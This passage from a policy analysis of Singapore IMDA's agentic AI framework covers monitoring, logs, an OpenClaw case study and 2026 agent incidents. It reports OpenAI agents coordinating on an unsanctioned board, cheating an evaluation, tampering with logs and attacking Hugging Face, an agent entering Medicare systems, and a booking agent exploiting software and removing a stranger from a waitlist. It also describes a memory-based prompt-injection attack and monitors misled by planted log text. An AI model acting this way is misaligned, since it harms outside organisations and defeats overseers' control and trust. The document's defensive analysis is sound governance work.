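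A fixed threshold of three refusals in a minute triggered the pause. IMDA recommends alerts for unauthorised access attempts and for too many repeated calls, but leaves the deployer to set the threshold. A single refusal may only mean that the agent confused two database names. However, IMDA also lists an attempt at unauthorised access as an example of when to stop an agent, so a deployer with very sensitive records might pause it after one refusal.

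A fixed threshold misses an agent that changes its approach. After two refusals, the agent might get the same records through a reporting tool it is allowed to use. Anomaly detection could catch this by comparing the session with earlier ones. If agents fixing web pages almost never open the reporting tool, and this one downloads 4,000 records, the software flags it. A new agent has no history of normal behaviour to compare against, so the alerts will be least reliable in the first weeks after release.

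IMDA's third method is to have agents monitor other agents. A monitoring agent could read the developer's request and check whether fixing a search page requires 4,000 residents' records. It can assess cases that no rule covers. However, it may miss the same problems as the agent it monitors if both use the same model, and an attacker may be able to mislead it with text planted in the log.

IMDA advises deployers to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. Staff can review low-priority alerts at a scheduled time, while more serious ones may require pausing the agent until a person has reviewed them. For a catastrophic malfunction or a compromised agent, IMDA recommends terminating the agent and using a fallback. For example, if the coding agent found an administrator's password in a file and used it to enter the live database, the software could end the session and cancel the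 agent's access. Staff would then change the password and finish the repair by hand.

Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If an agent is stopped after converting half the records in a database to a new format, the website may not be able to read either half. Chang argues that teams must be able to undo an agent's changes cleanly, including changes to data, before they can trust agents to operate live systems.

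### When agents act faster than people can read

Monitoring produces far more text than staff can read. IMDA acknowledged in January that extracting useful information from these logs is hard, especially when serious anomalies need immediate attention. In the search-page example, the agent made a query every two seconds, and the engineer took six minutes to open the log. Without the automatic pause, the agent could have made another 180 queries in that time.

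Automated monitors reduce the reading, but they create false alarms. Suppose an organisation's agents take 500,000 actions a day, 50 of them harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

True alerts: 0.90 × 50 = 45

False alerts: 0.01 × 499,950 ≈ 5,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes about 168 hours of staff time a day. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 95 alerts a day, roughly half of them real, which one person could check in just over three hours. In both cases the monitor misses five harmful actions a day. Making a monitor less sensitive usually reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more harmful actions.

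GovTech has some experience with this problem in Prelude, its automated code reviewer. According to Chang, engineers rated about half of Prelude's comments as a good catch or genuinely helpful. That rate is useful when engineers can dismiss a comment in seconds, but it would be disruptive if each false alarm stopped someone's work. The ratings also don't measure how many faults Prelude missed.

A person who looks at an agent's work may still not understand it. Chang describes using Claude Code on a program he hadn't touched for months. The agent found the right files, made the changes and ran the tests, and he approved the result. Afterwards, he realised he didn't know what had changed or why it worked.

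IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026), a paper on managing the risks of AI models, concludes that people should often set and enforce an agent's limits beforehand rather than approve each output. The search-page example supports this, because the database's access control kept the records safe, while the monitor only revealed that the agent had tried to reach them. If the agent had been allowed to read the records and email them to an outsider, an alert two seconds later would not have stopped the leak.

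In May, IMDA added runtime controls, which act while the agent is working. A rate limit, for example, caps how often an agent may use a tool. If the coding agent could query a database only once a minute, it would make six queries in the engineer's six minutes instead of 180. The limit would also slow legitimate work, so rate limits suit risky tools better than routine ones.

IMDA added in May that some human review helps detect behaviour nobody anticipated, and that deployers should use what they learn from monitoring to improve their tests. GovTech could, for instance, add a test in which an agent has too little data and must ask for more instead of trying to get it another way.

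### Logs that nobody can delete

Another May addition is that nobody should be able to delete the record of an agent's failures. An agent with broad access to files could erase its own log, by mistake or because an attacker told it to. An employee might also delete the record of an embarrassing failure before an audit. A deployer can guard against both by immediately sending each log entry to a separate system, where the agent's account and its developers' accounts can add entries but not change or remove them.

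Permanent logs are also a risk because they may contain the data that the controls are meant to protect. If an agent reads residents' addresses and the log stores the full result, the deployer has another copy to secure. The deployer could instead log which records the agent opened, without their contents. IMDA's advice on logs does not cover how long to keep them.

### Reviewing changes after release

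Monitoring may also show that an agent is behaving differently because someone changed the system around it. Under IMDA's May advice on change management, a change in an agent's autonomy is as material as a new model, so either may need a full review. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

Several of GovTech's own changes would trigger a review under this advice. Connecting Figma gives the agents a new tool, and admitting contractors changes who gives them instructions. The optional sandbox lets an agent run commands without approval, which is a change in autonomy and therefore material. The same applies when a vendor changes a setting, as Anthropic did in August when it made automated checks the default in Claude Code. To know when such a change needs review, a deployer needs advance notice from the vendor or a regular check of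 its own settings.

Full reviews may be too slow for products that change every few weeks. Chang describes a prototype that takes two weeks to build, then waits three weeks for a security review, a month for hosting approval, two weeks for a data review, and then for a committee that meets quarterly. He writes that coding tools already change faster than the government's central approval process can keep up with, and proposes delegating those approvals, with periodic reports to the centre.

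Delegation would be safer if the centre approved combinations of model, tools and code in advance. Chang points out that a model hosted in Singapore with read-only tools poses a different risk from one hosted overseas with broad access. A team could switch freely between approved combinations and request a full review only for a new one. The approval would still have to specify the model's version, because an update can change an agent's behaviour even if its tools and permissions stay the same.

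## OpenClaw: an assistant that employees install themselves

GovTech handed out its coding agents itself, so it could decide which developers received them. Employers have no such control over OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant that anyone can download. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. Users message it through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, and it carries out tasks on their computer or in the cloud. Many use it to organise their inbox and calendar or to write code, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026). It typically relies on an outside language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, to plan its work.

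IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, applies all four dimensions of the agentic framework to OpenClaw. It draws on the experience of GovTech, CSA, Grab, Microsoft, Tencent, the testing firm AIDX and Stability Solutions. Six days later, IMDA added a one-page summary of the case study to version 1.5 of the framework.

### Why it spread and where it is weak

IMDA attributes OpenClaw's popularity mainly to four features that work with little setup. Each also creates a weakness.

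| Feature | Why users like it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to local files and systems | It can find a contract or run a program by itself | Unless the user turns on a sandbox, it can open anything the user's account can, including stored login keys |
| Chat apps | Users can give it work from a phone | In a shared channel, it may obey anyone who can post |
| Long-term memory | It learns the user's preferences | Planted instructions can survive a restart |
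| Skills, which are files that teach it new tasks | Users can add abilities without writing them | Strangers write many of the skills, and some are malicious |

The software was also immature. It began as a hobby project that Steinberger built largely by prompting an AI, and he released it without extensive security testing. By late April, the vulnerability database OpenCVE listed more than 400 flaws related to OpenClaw. More than 100 were rated "high" severity, and more than ten were rated "critical", meaning that a remote attacker could easily take full control without logging in. Developers had released more than 100 updates by then and fixed many of the flaws, but the fixes protect only users who install them.

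Skills were another route for attackers. The security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on the public marketplace ClawHub on 1 February, and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers but installed software that steals data from Apple computers.

Attackers can also spread an instruction across several messages. In IMDA's example, OpenClaw stores a note to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. It also stores a separate note to export any such collection to an outside backup. Both notes look reasonable and may arrive weeks apart. When the user next asks for a financial report, OpenClaw combines the notes and sends the data to the attacker. A filter that checks each message separately would probably miss the attack.

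Data can also leave the computer without an attack. To plan its work, OpenClaw may send the user's messages, files and emails to the company that runs the model. An employee who asks for a summary of a client's contract may not realise that she is sharing it with another company.

### No vendor and no purchase

In most of the other case studies, a team at the company built the agent or could question its supplier. OpenClaw is free, so an employee can install it without involving the purchasing department, and no vendor contract covers security or data protection. The employee chooses the model, permissions and skills, or accepts the defaults, which IMDA calls permissive. IMDA wants users to accept the risks of broad access as "an intentional decision", not because they overlooked a setting.

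*OpenClaw Enterprise*, an announcement on the project's blog (Lin, 2026), says that IT departments in most organisations ban agents like OpenClaw by default. But *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, in the French trade publication LeMagIT, warns security chiefs that employees may adopt OpenClaw without their approval. An employer can block it on office computers, but an employee may still run it on her own laptop and connect it to her work email. The employer then has no record of what the agent did. The employee may not have one either, because OpenClaw by default keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears when it restarts.

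OpenClaw Enterprise, which Lin announced on 29 September, is meant to give organisations central control over permissions and audits. It is free, but organisations have to run it on their own infrastructure. Lin considered it ready for internal pilots and expected version 1.0 later in 2026.

### IMDA's advice under the four dimensions

The case study contains 27 recommendations, distributed very unevenly:

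| Dimension | Number | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks | 5 | Keep OpenClaw away from critical systems and financial transactions; run it on a separate device or cloud server, without administrator rights; use several narrow agents instead of one with access to everything |
| Make humans accountable | 3 | Require approval for payments, important deletions, messages to outsiders and code that runs in live systems; enforce this through the system where possible |
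| Technical controls and processes | 18 | Tighten the default settings; give the agent its own accounts; use only trusted skills; test the safeguards; keep logs; install updates; rebuild the system after an attack |
| End-user responsibility | 1 | Train employees or give them clear guidance on use |

Much of this applies the structural controls and checkpoints from the earlier cases to a new product. The advice on rebuilding matters more for OpenClaw because an instruction planted in its memory would remain after a restart. IMDA therefore recommends restoring the whole system from a clean copy and checking any memory or connected service outside it.

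IMDA also recommends testing safeguards by trying to break them. For example, the user can ask OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. She should also refuse approval and see what OpenClaw does next.

Following the advice makes OpenClaw less useful. An assistant on a separate laptop can't find a contract on its owner's main computer, and one that needs approval for every email can't answer customers overnight. IMDA acknowledges this trade-off and leaves users to decide how much risk to accept.

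### What a small firm could do

Two weeks later, CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) divided the advice into a short list for individuals and a longer one for organisations. A small firm is an organisation but may have no more technical skill than an individual. For example, an employee at a property agency with eight staff and no IT department might use OpenClaw to answer enquiries and book viewings.

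| Advice | Could the agency follow it? |
|---|---|
| Use a separate device and an account without administrator rights | Yes, with a spare laptop |
| Keep sensitive data out of reach | Yes, by not copying bank records or clients' identity documents to the laptop |
| Give the agent its own accounts | Yes, with a new email address and a calendar that contains only viewings |
| Install updates and keep logs | Yes, if someone is responsible for it |
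| Use only trusted skills | Partly; it can't inspect their code, but it can do without them |
| Enforce approval through the system | Partly; it could let the agent write emails but not send them, if the email service offers that setting |
| Send all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a server that checks each request and adds the real passwords | No, not without a specialist |
| Monitor for unusual behaviour and test resistance to prompt injection | No, not without a specialist |

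CSA's two lists don't match this division exactly. The list for organisations includes giving staff clear guidance, which any firm can do, while the list for individuals includes checking where a skill came from, which may take some expertise.

The agency can therefore limit what OpenClaw reaches, but it would struggle to notice an attack. If an attacker's email caused the agent to forward every client's phone number, the staff might find out only when clients complained. With no one to watch OpenClaw, the agency should give it only data that the agency could tolerate losing.

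### What to tell people who deal with an agent

The OpenClaw study's only recommendation under the fourth dimension concerns employees. The framework covers two groups. People who interact with an organisation's agent, such as customers, mainly need information. Employees who use agents in their own work need the same information plus training.

IMDA listed five things to tell the first group in January, and expanded two of them in May:

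| What to tell users | Added in May | At the property agency |
|---|---|---|
| They are dealing with an agent | Say so where the interaction takes place, not only in separate documents | A notice at the start of the chat |
| What the agent may do and decide | Nothing | It can book viewings but can't accept offers |
| How it collects, stores and uses their data | Nothing | An outside company's model processes their messages |
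| What they are responsible for | Where appropriate, let them set their own approval limits within the organisation's | They should check the address and time of a viewing |
| Whom to contact if something goes wrong | Nothing | The name and number of an employee |

An employee who connects OpenClaw to her own WhatsApp account can easily leave customers unaware that they are dealing with an AI agent. They see her name and number and reasonably assume that she wrote the reply. If her employer doesn't know about the agent, nobody else will add a notice.

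Telling users to check an agent's answers helps only if they can. A buyer can confirm a viewing time by calling the office, but if the agent wrongly tells him a flat has been sold, he has little reason to call. The agency would have to find that mistake itself.

### Workday's fact sheets

Workday, which sells software for finance and HR departments, provided an example of transparency for the May text. It uses its own agents to screen job candidates and schedule interviews. When an employee contacts an agent through Slack or Microsoft Teams, they see a notice that the tool uses AI and supports a limited range of actions.

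Workday's fact sheets also list what its agents cannot do. The agents can compare candidates with a job's requirements, summarise their profiles and send reminders to interviewers, but they can't decide whom to hire or promote, or initiate changes to an employee's records. A manager who reads this knows that she still has to make the decision herself, even when an agent rates a candidate highly. When an agent makes a recommendation in a sensitive area such as recruitment, it also explains which data and factors it considered and notes any uncertainties.

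The case study doesn't explain how Workday enforces these limits. If they exist only in an agent's instructions, a manager may rely too much on the fact sheet. Someone also has to update the sheet whenever the agent gets a new tool.

The property agency could write a similar page for OpenClaw, but only the employee who configured it would know what to include, and she might not have checked what the agent can access until she wrote it down.

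### Ant International's workflow specifications

Ant International, a payments company, is testing the High-Order Program framework, a system that lets employees define agents for tasks such as cybersecurity. An employee describes a goal in ordinary language, and software called an agent builder writes a specification of each step and its limits. The employee can change the specification, and the builder turns it into code only after the employee confirms it.

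If a task has no established procedure, the builder proposes several approaches with a confidence score for each. In the May case study, an employee asks whether any outgoing connections look like a reverse shell, an attack in which malicious code makes a victim's computer connect to the attacker's. The builder proposes checking file names, file locations and the addresses the computer contacts. Once the employee agrees, the same procedure can run repeatedly.

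The resulting workflow also checks its own output. For example, it may try to reconstruct the original task from the answer, or compare the answer with those of other language models. If a check fails, it retries and notifies the user, stopping after a set number of failures.

Workday's staff receive an explanation of a finished agent, whereas Ant's staff can correct a mistake before the agent runs. A compliance officer who can't read code could notice that a specification omits a required approval. But she confirms only the text, so she wouldn't see an error made in translating it into code unless a later check caught it.

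Readable instructions also don't replace knowledge of the task. An attacker could give malicious code an ordinary file name, put it in an ordinary folder and connect it to a reputable cloud service, and it would pass all three proposed checks. A security specialist might ask for a fourth check, such as which program started the connection, but a beginner could understand the whole specification and approve it without one.

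### What employees should learn

For employees who work through agents, IMDA has recommended three kinds of training since January.

- **Basic knowledge:** which tasks suit an agent, how to instruct it, and what it can do. For instance, an employee should know not to use it for confidential data if company policy forbids this.
- **Oversight:** common failures, such as invented facts or an agent that gets stuck in a loop after an error, with refresher courses as the tools change. In May, IMDA added that employees should be able to report mistakes so that the organisation can improve the agent.
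- **Their own trade:** enough practice to keep the job's core skills, which IMDA tied to business continuity in May.

### Evidence on lost skills

IMDA's May text cites *Generative AI at Work* as an example of research on lost skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites the same paper among field experiments that found workers performed better with AI. Better results with AI don't show whether people can still do the work alone, so experiments that test people after taking the AI away are more relevant.

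Fan reviews several studies. In one, Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who delegated the work seemed to learn less than those who stayed engaged with it, but the engineers chose their own approach, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

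The design of the AI tool also matters. Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students math practice problems. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than a control group in practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A tutor that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice results by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. In a third experiment, with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts.

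AI can also make people give up sooner. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), one group had AI help with the first 12 problems. Without that help, they then solved fewer problems and skipped more than the control group. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar fall in performance on logic puzzles among people who had asked for help. Later skill depended more on how much independent reasoning people kept doing than on how often they used the AI.

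These experiments mostly tested people learning something over a short period. Two studies of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, included experienced professionals. Both were about software that highlights possible polyps, growths that can become cancerous.

The Polish study, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of the examinations before and 22.4% of those after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or some other trend could explain part of the fall.

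*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
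| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after AI than before it. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly either, but the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

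The evidence supports IMDA's concern most clearly for people who are still learning and let AI do the thinking. The evidence for experienced staff is mixed. It is also indirect, because the doctors still performed every examination themselves, whereas an employee may hand a whole task to an agent for months. Fan concludes that existing research cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

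### When the agent stops

Lost skills become a business problem when the agent is unavailable. Suppose the property agency's OpenClaw assistant arranges 60 viewings a day. If it stops, staff who know the procedure need 15 minutes for each viewing:

60 × 15 minutes = 15 hours

Two employees could do that in a working day. If they have forgotten which tenants to call and where the keys are, each viewing might take 40 minutes:

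60 × 40 minutes = 40 hours

That would take five of the agency's eight employees. An agency that rebuilds OpenClaw after an attack, as IMDA advises, also has to expect such interruptions.

The agency could prepare by arranging viewings by hand one day a month, with new employees taking part. It could also have new employees plan a viewing before they see the agent's version, since hints did less harm than solutions in the experiment with students.

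A second person also needs to understand the agent. If the employee who installed OpenClaw resigns, her colleagues may not know which accounts it uses, what instructions it has stored or how to turn it off.

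## Agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026

When Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, announced the agent testing kit on 14 October, he gave three recent examples of agents behaving in unintended ways. An experimental OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system, an agent booking a gym class had removed someone else from the waitlist, and Meta's Muse agent had given a seller's home address to a buyer. In reporting the speech, Chee added a larger case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. All four became public after IMDA released version 1.5 in May, so IMDA wrote its list of risks without knowing about them.

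### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill with ExploitGym at the time. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for a total of six days. Two worked for METR, a research nonprofit, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's resulting report (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July.

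About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. They developed a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, according to the summary of findings by Redwood researcher Greenblatt in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, though the public had previously heard of only one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

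Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving, Defense One (2026) reported. She also said the agents kept coordinating after they had found the test's answers, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics

OpenAI discovered the Australian incident while reviewing its earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face break-in. An agent researching public healthcare costs had entered non-public areas of the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's statement and reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch, counts four affected government systems and gives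 most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the system |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity in its records |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
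| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly calls the incident a hack |

OpenAI and the government disagree about what the agent did. OpenAI says it accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both say there is no evidence that it reached personal records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

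No patients are therefore known to have been harmed, but the delay could have been serious if the agent had reached medical records. OpenAI took about eight of the 12 weeks before the email to notice what its agent had done, and for most of the other four it knew but had not told the agency. OpenAI says it wanted to complete its investigation and then send a detailed account, but concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government was also slow, taking 12 days after the email arrived to ask OpenAI for details.

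### A gym class in Melbourne

On 10 August, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, running Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent found a weakness in the gym's booking software and used it to book classes months earlier than the gym allowed. According to *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026), which retells the ABC report, the agent also removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked it to do.

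Sharma called this Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack. Six weeks later, the government disclosed the Medicare incident, which had happened in June.

The harm was small, since a stranger lost only a place in a queue. But the same agent could do something similar wherever a business has a comparable weakness. *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026) notes that many small businesses do. Dental patients, for example, would have more to lose from a cancelled appointment.

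### A keyboard sale in Toronto

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse agreed to a low price for a keyboard, gave a buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. At 9:27, Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. These times come from a message by Muse that Robb posted, according to *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026).

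David Singleton of Meta's Muse team said he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that Meta had looked into similar reports before and found that Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer had arrived.

However, Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, according to Arntz (2026) in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, which credits Business Insider. It was therefore unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them, as Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*.

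IMDA's January definition of unauthorised actions included skipping an approval that company policy requires, and in May IMDA added ignoring an instruction to ask first. Muse did not ignore such an instruction, because Robb gave it only after the failed pickup. Muse may have skipped a required approval, because Meta says Muse checks with users before sensitive actions. Whether Muse broke that policy depends on whether Meta counts sending a user's address to a stranger as sensitive when the user has entered it for pickups.

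Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Robb and the buyer later made amends, and that Meta discussed with Robb what had gone wrong. Robb can change Muse's settings, but he cannot undo the disclosure, because the buyer still knows where he lives.

### Three questions about each incident

The table compares the incidents with IMDA's five kinds of harm and its recommended measures. The last two columns are judgements about who could most easily have prevented each incident.

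| Incident | Harms on IMDA's list | Measures that applied | Who could best have prevented it | Does IMDA address that party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unauthorised actions; attempted tampering with records | Sandboxes and monitoring (January); logs that nobody can delete (May) | OpenAI, which was testing its own model | Only in part; it built and ran the agents but had not deployed them |
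| Medicare statistics | Unauthorised actions; a data breach | Limits on access to outside systems, and monitoring (January) | OpenAI, and Services Australia by securing its system | OpenAI in part; Services Australia only if it deploys agents itself |
| Gym class | Unauthorised actions | Approval for atypical actions (January); refusal by default where no approval policy exists (May) | Andrew, and the supplier of the booking software | No; one was a private user and the other had no role in running the agent |
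| Keyboard sale | A data breach; erroneous actions; possibly unauthorised actions | Approval before sending communications (January); a notice to the buyer during the chat (May) | Meta, and Robb through his settings | Meta yes, as a company that builds and runs an agent; Robb no |

IMDA's list of harms covers all four incidents, and its measures are relevant to each. For example, if Muse had needed approval before sending an address, Robb could have refused. If the buyer had known that an agent was answering, he might have asked to hear from Robb before travelling.

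The last column is less reassuring because only Meta clearly belongs to the framework's audience, and only if that audience includes companies that offer agents to the public as well as those that use them in their own work.

### Whether the risks are familiar

In version 1.5, IMDA calls the risks of agents "familiar" because agents are software systems built on language models. Its examples include hallucination, bias, data leakage, prompt injection and SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field.

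The keyboard sale fits this description fairly well. Older programs also send information that their users would rather keep private, usually because someone misunderstood a setting. The gym's weakness was also familiar, in that a human hacker could have used it.

But in both SQL injection and prompt injection, an attacker exploits a system. In the incidents at Hugging Face, in Australia and at the gym, the agent itself was the intruder. Ordinary booking software reports that a class is full and stops. Andrew's agent had a goal, some skill at finding weaknesses, and no effective limit on using that skill to reach the goal.

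This difference exposes a gap in threat modelling and taint tracing, which IMDA has recommended since January, because both are used to find ways an outsider could misuse the agent. Suppose a company wants to give its staff an agent that books gym classes. A taint map would show where text from the gym's website could go, including into the agent's memory. It would not show that the agent might attack the booking system if a class is full, which could happen even if all the text on the website were harmless.

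The company could find this problem by testing what the agent does when it cannot reach its goal legitimately. It could build a closed copy of a booking site, fill every class, leave a known weakness in the software, and count how often the agent simply reports that the classes are full. The October kit includes related checks on whether an agent respected its permissions and boundaries.

The Hugging Face incident is less familiar because the agents coordinated with each other. IMDA added a section on interacting agents in May, and its category of emergent behaviour is broad enough to include what happened. However, the section's sample controls for exchanges between agents, such as structured messages and limits on shared memory, apply to channels the deployer has set up, and OpenAI's agents used a channel that nobody had approved. A deployer with many agents should therefore also monitor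 for communication between agents that are supposed to be separate.

The incident also shows the limits of the structural controls that IMDA prefers. Each agent was in a sandbox, which is one such control, but hundreds of agents still attacked an outside company. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Written instructions would hardly have worked better, so the practical lesson is to assume that a sandbox can fail and to add monitoring outside it that can stop the agents.

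This may not apply directly to an office agent, because the agents' assigned work in ExploitGym already involved exploiting software and the main model was an unreleased prototype. In the gym incident, Andrew's agent ran on Claude rather than an unreleased prototype, and its assigned task was an everyday errand.

### Whether the deployer is the right party to guide

OpenAI was responsible for two of the four incidents, a private user started another, and the fourth involved a consumer product. The main party was never a typical deployer, such as a bank with a customer-service agent. Chee also reported that, soon after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic, Meta and Google said their own agents had hacked other organisations.

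These four incidents are not a representative sample. An organisation may go public when another organisation's agent breaks into its system, but a company whose refund agent pays the wrong customers can correct the payments without disclosing the mistake. The incidents show that some serious failures happen before any deployer is involved, but not that deployers cause fewer failures than developers.

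The framework may not have applied to OpenAI. Bird & Bird reads it as applying to organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, and the Hugging Face prototype was still being tested. Some of IMDA's advice would still have suited the situation, especially its warning to weigh a test's realism against the damage that agents with working tools could do.

For consumer agents, there is also a statistical reason to focus on the company behind the product. Arntz cites a report that users downloaded Muse three million times in its first week. Suppose each download represents one user, and Muse wrongly discloses an address for one user in 100,000 each week:

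3,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 30 disclosures a week

The assistant would seem reliable to almost every user, and even a careful user could not discover the problem by trying it out. Someone would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 100,000, by the rule of thumb from the section on testing. Meta can run that many tests and see complaints from all its users, whereas Robb could see only his own listing.

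Meta had built safeguards into Muse. According to Techlicious, Meta says that a second system, Sentinel, approves every internet request before Muse sends it, that users get a notification before anything sensitive happens, and that it keeps a full record of the agent's actions. But Robb had switched Muse on to send replies on Marketplace, so a check on internet requests might not have blocked this one. A notification is also weaker than a checkpoint if the agent goes ahead without waiting for an answer.

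Guidance for deployers also doesn't reach the victims. Other parties' agents harmed Hugging Face, Services Australia and the gym, and the person on the waitlist may never have used an agent, so better limits on the victims' own agents would not have protected them. The gym needed booking software that lets members cancel only their own places, and Services Australia needed someone to recognise an urgent warning in a public inbox and pass it on the same day.

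### What IMDA could say in reply

IMDA could point out that it had warned of much of this. It listed unauthorised actions as a risk in January, and Computer Weekly highlighted them in its report on the launch. IMDA also wrote that outcomes become less predictable as agents interact, that deployers cannot anticipate every risk, and that some tools should run only in sandboxes. Right after calling the risks familiar, it added that they can "manifest differently" in an agent. On this reading, IMDA was describing where the risks come from, without promising that old defences would be enough.

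This is a good defence of the list of harms but a weaker one of the methods. A deployer that follows the advice on threat modelling and taint tracing will look mainly for outsiders who might misuse its agent. IMDA could fix this in the next version with a short addition asking deployers to consider what an agent might do to other people's systems when it cannot finish its task.

IMDA could defend its choice of audience by saying that it never claimed to govern model developers. The 2024 framework covers them, as well as incident reporting. Ng announced a separate taskforce for potential victims on the same day as the testing kit. It brings together more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI to strengthen their sector's defences against AI-enabled attacks, and should publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027, AsiaOne reported. Gyms and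 health agencies are outside that sector but could still use the guidelines.

A document for deployers is still useful, because most organisations will never train a model but many will use an agent. Its limits matter when a deployer relies on a developer's testing. A bank can restrict an agent's tools, but it cannot find out for itself whether the underlying model attacked outside systems during training. When following IMDA's May advice to ask suppliers what their agents can do, the bank could also ask about such incidents and how quickly the developer would tell it of a new one. In the Australian case, the wait would have been nearly four weeks from when OpenAI found out.

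## The framework's legal force and Singapore's debate on binding rules

Companies in Singapore can legally ignore the agentic framework. IMDA cannot fine them for doing so, and they don't have to register their agents or show that the agents meet the guidance. Singapore also has no general AI statute. It relies on existing laws and voluntary frameworks, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026). Those existing laws apply to deployers, and Bird & Bird pointed out at the launch that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

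Which law applies depends on what the agent does. In October 2025, three months before the launch, MDDI (2025) told Parliament that broad legislation already covered many AI risks, citing the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act. An agent that rejects job applicants because of their race would raise a fair employment question, while one that leaks customers' records would mainly be a matter for PDPC, the privacy regulator.

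### An agent that leaks customer records

Suppose the online shop's agent emails 3,000 customers to tell them their kettles will arrive late. It attaches the whole delivery list to each email, so every customer receives the names, addresses and telephone numbers of all the others.

The Personal Data Protection Act requires the shop to make reasonable security arrangements for the data it holds. It also requires organisations to report any breach within three days of establishing that it affects 500 or more people. PDPC could then investigate, order changes, accept a promise of improvement or impose a fine. The maximum fine is S$1 million or 10% of the organisation's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. A shop with a turnover of S$5 million could therefore be fined up to S$1 million, and one with a turnover of S$50 million up to S$5 million.

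Customers and other regulators could also act:

| Source of liability | When it would apply | Possible result | Would following the framework help? |
|---|---|---|---|
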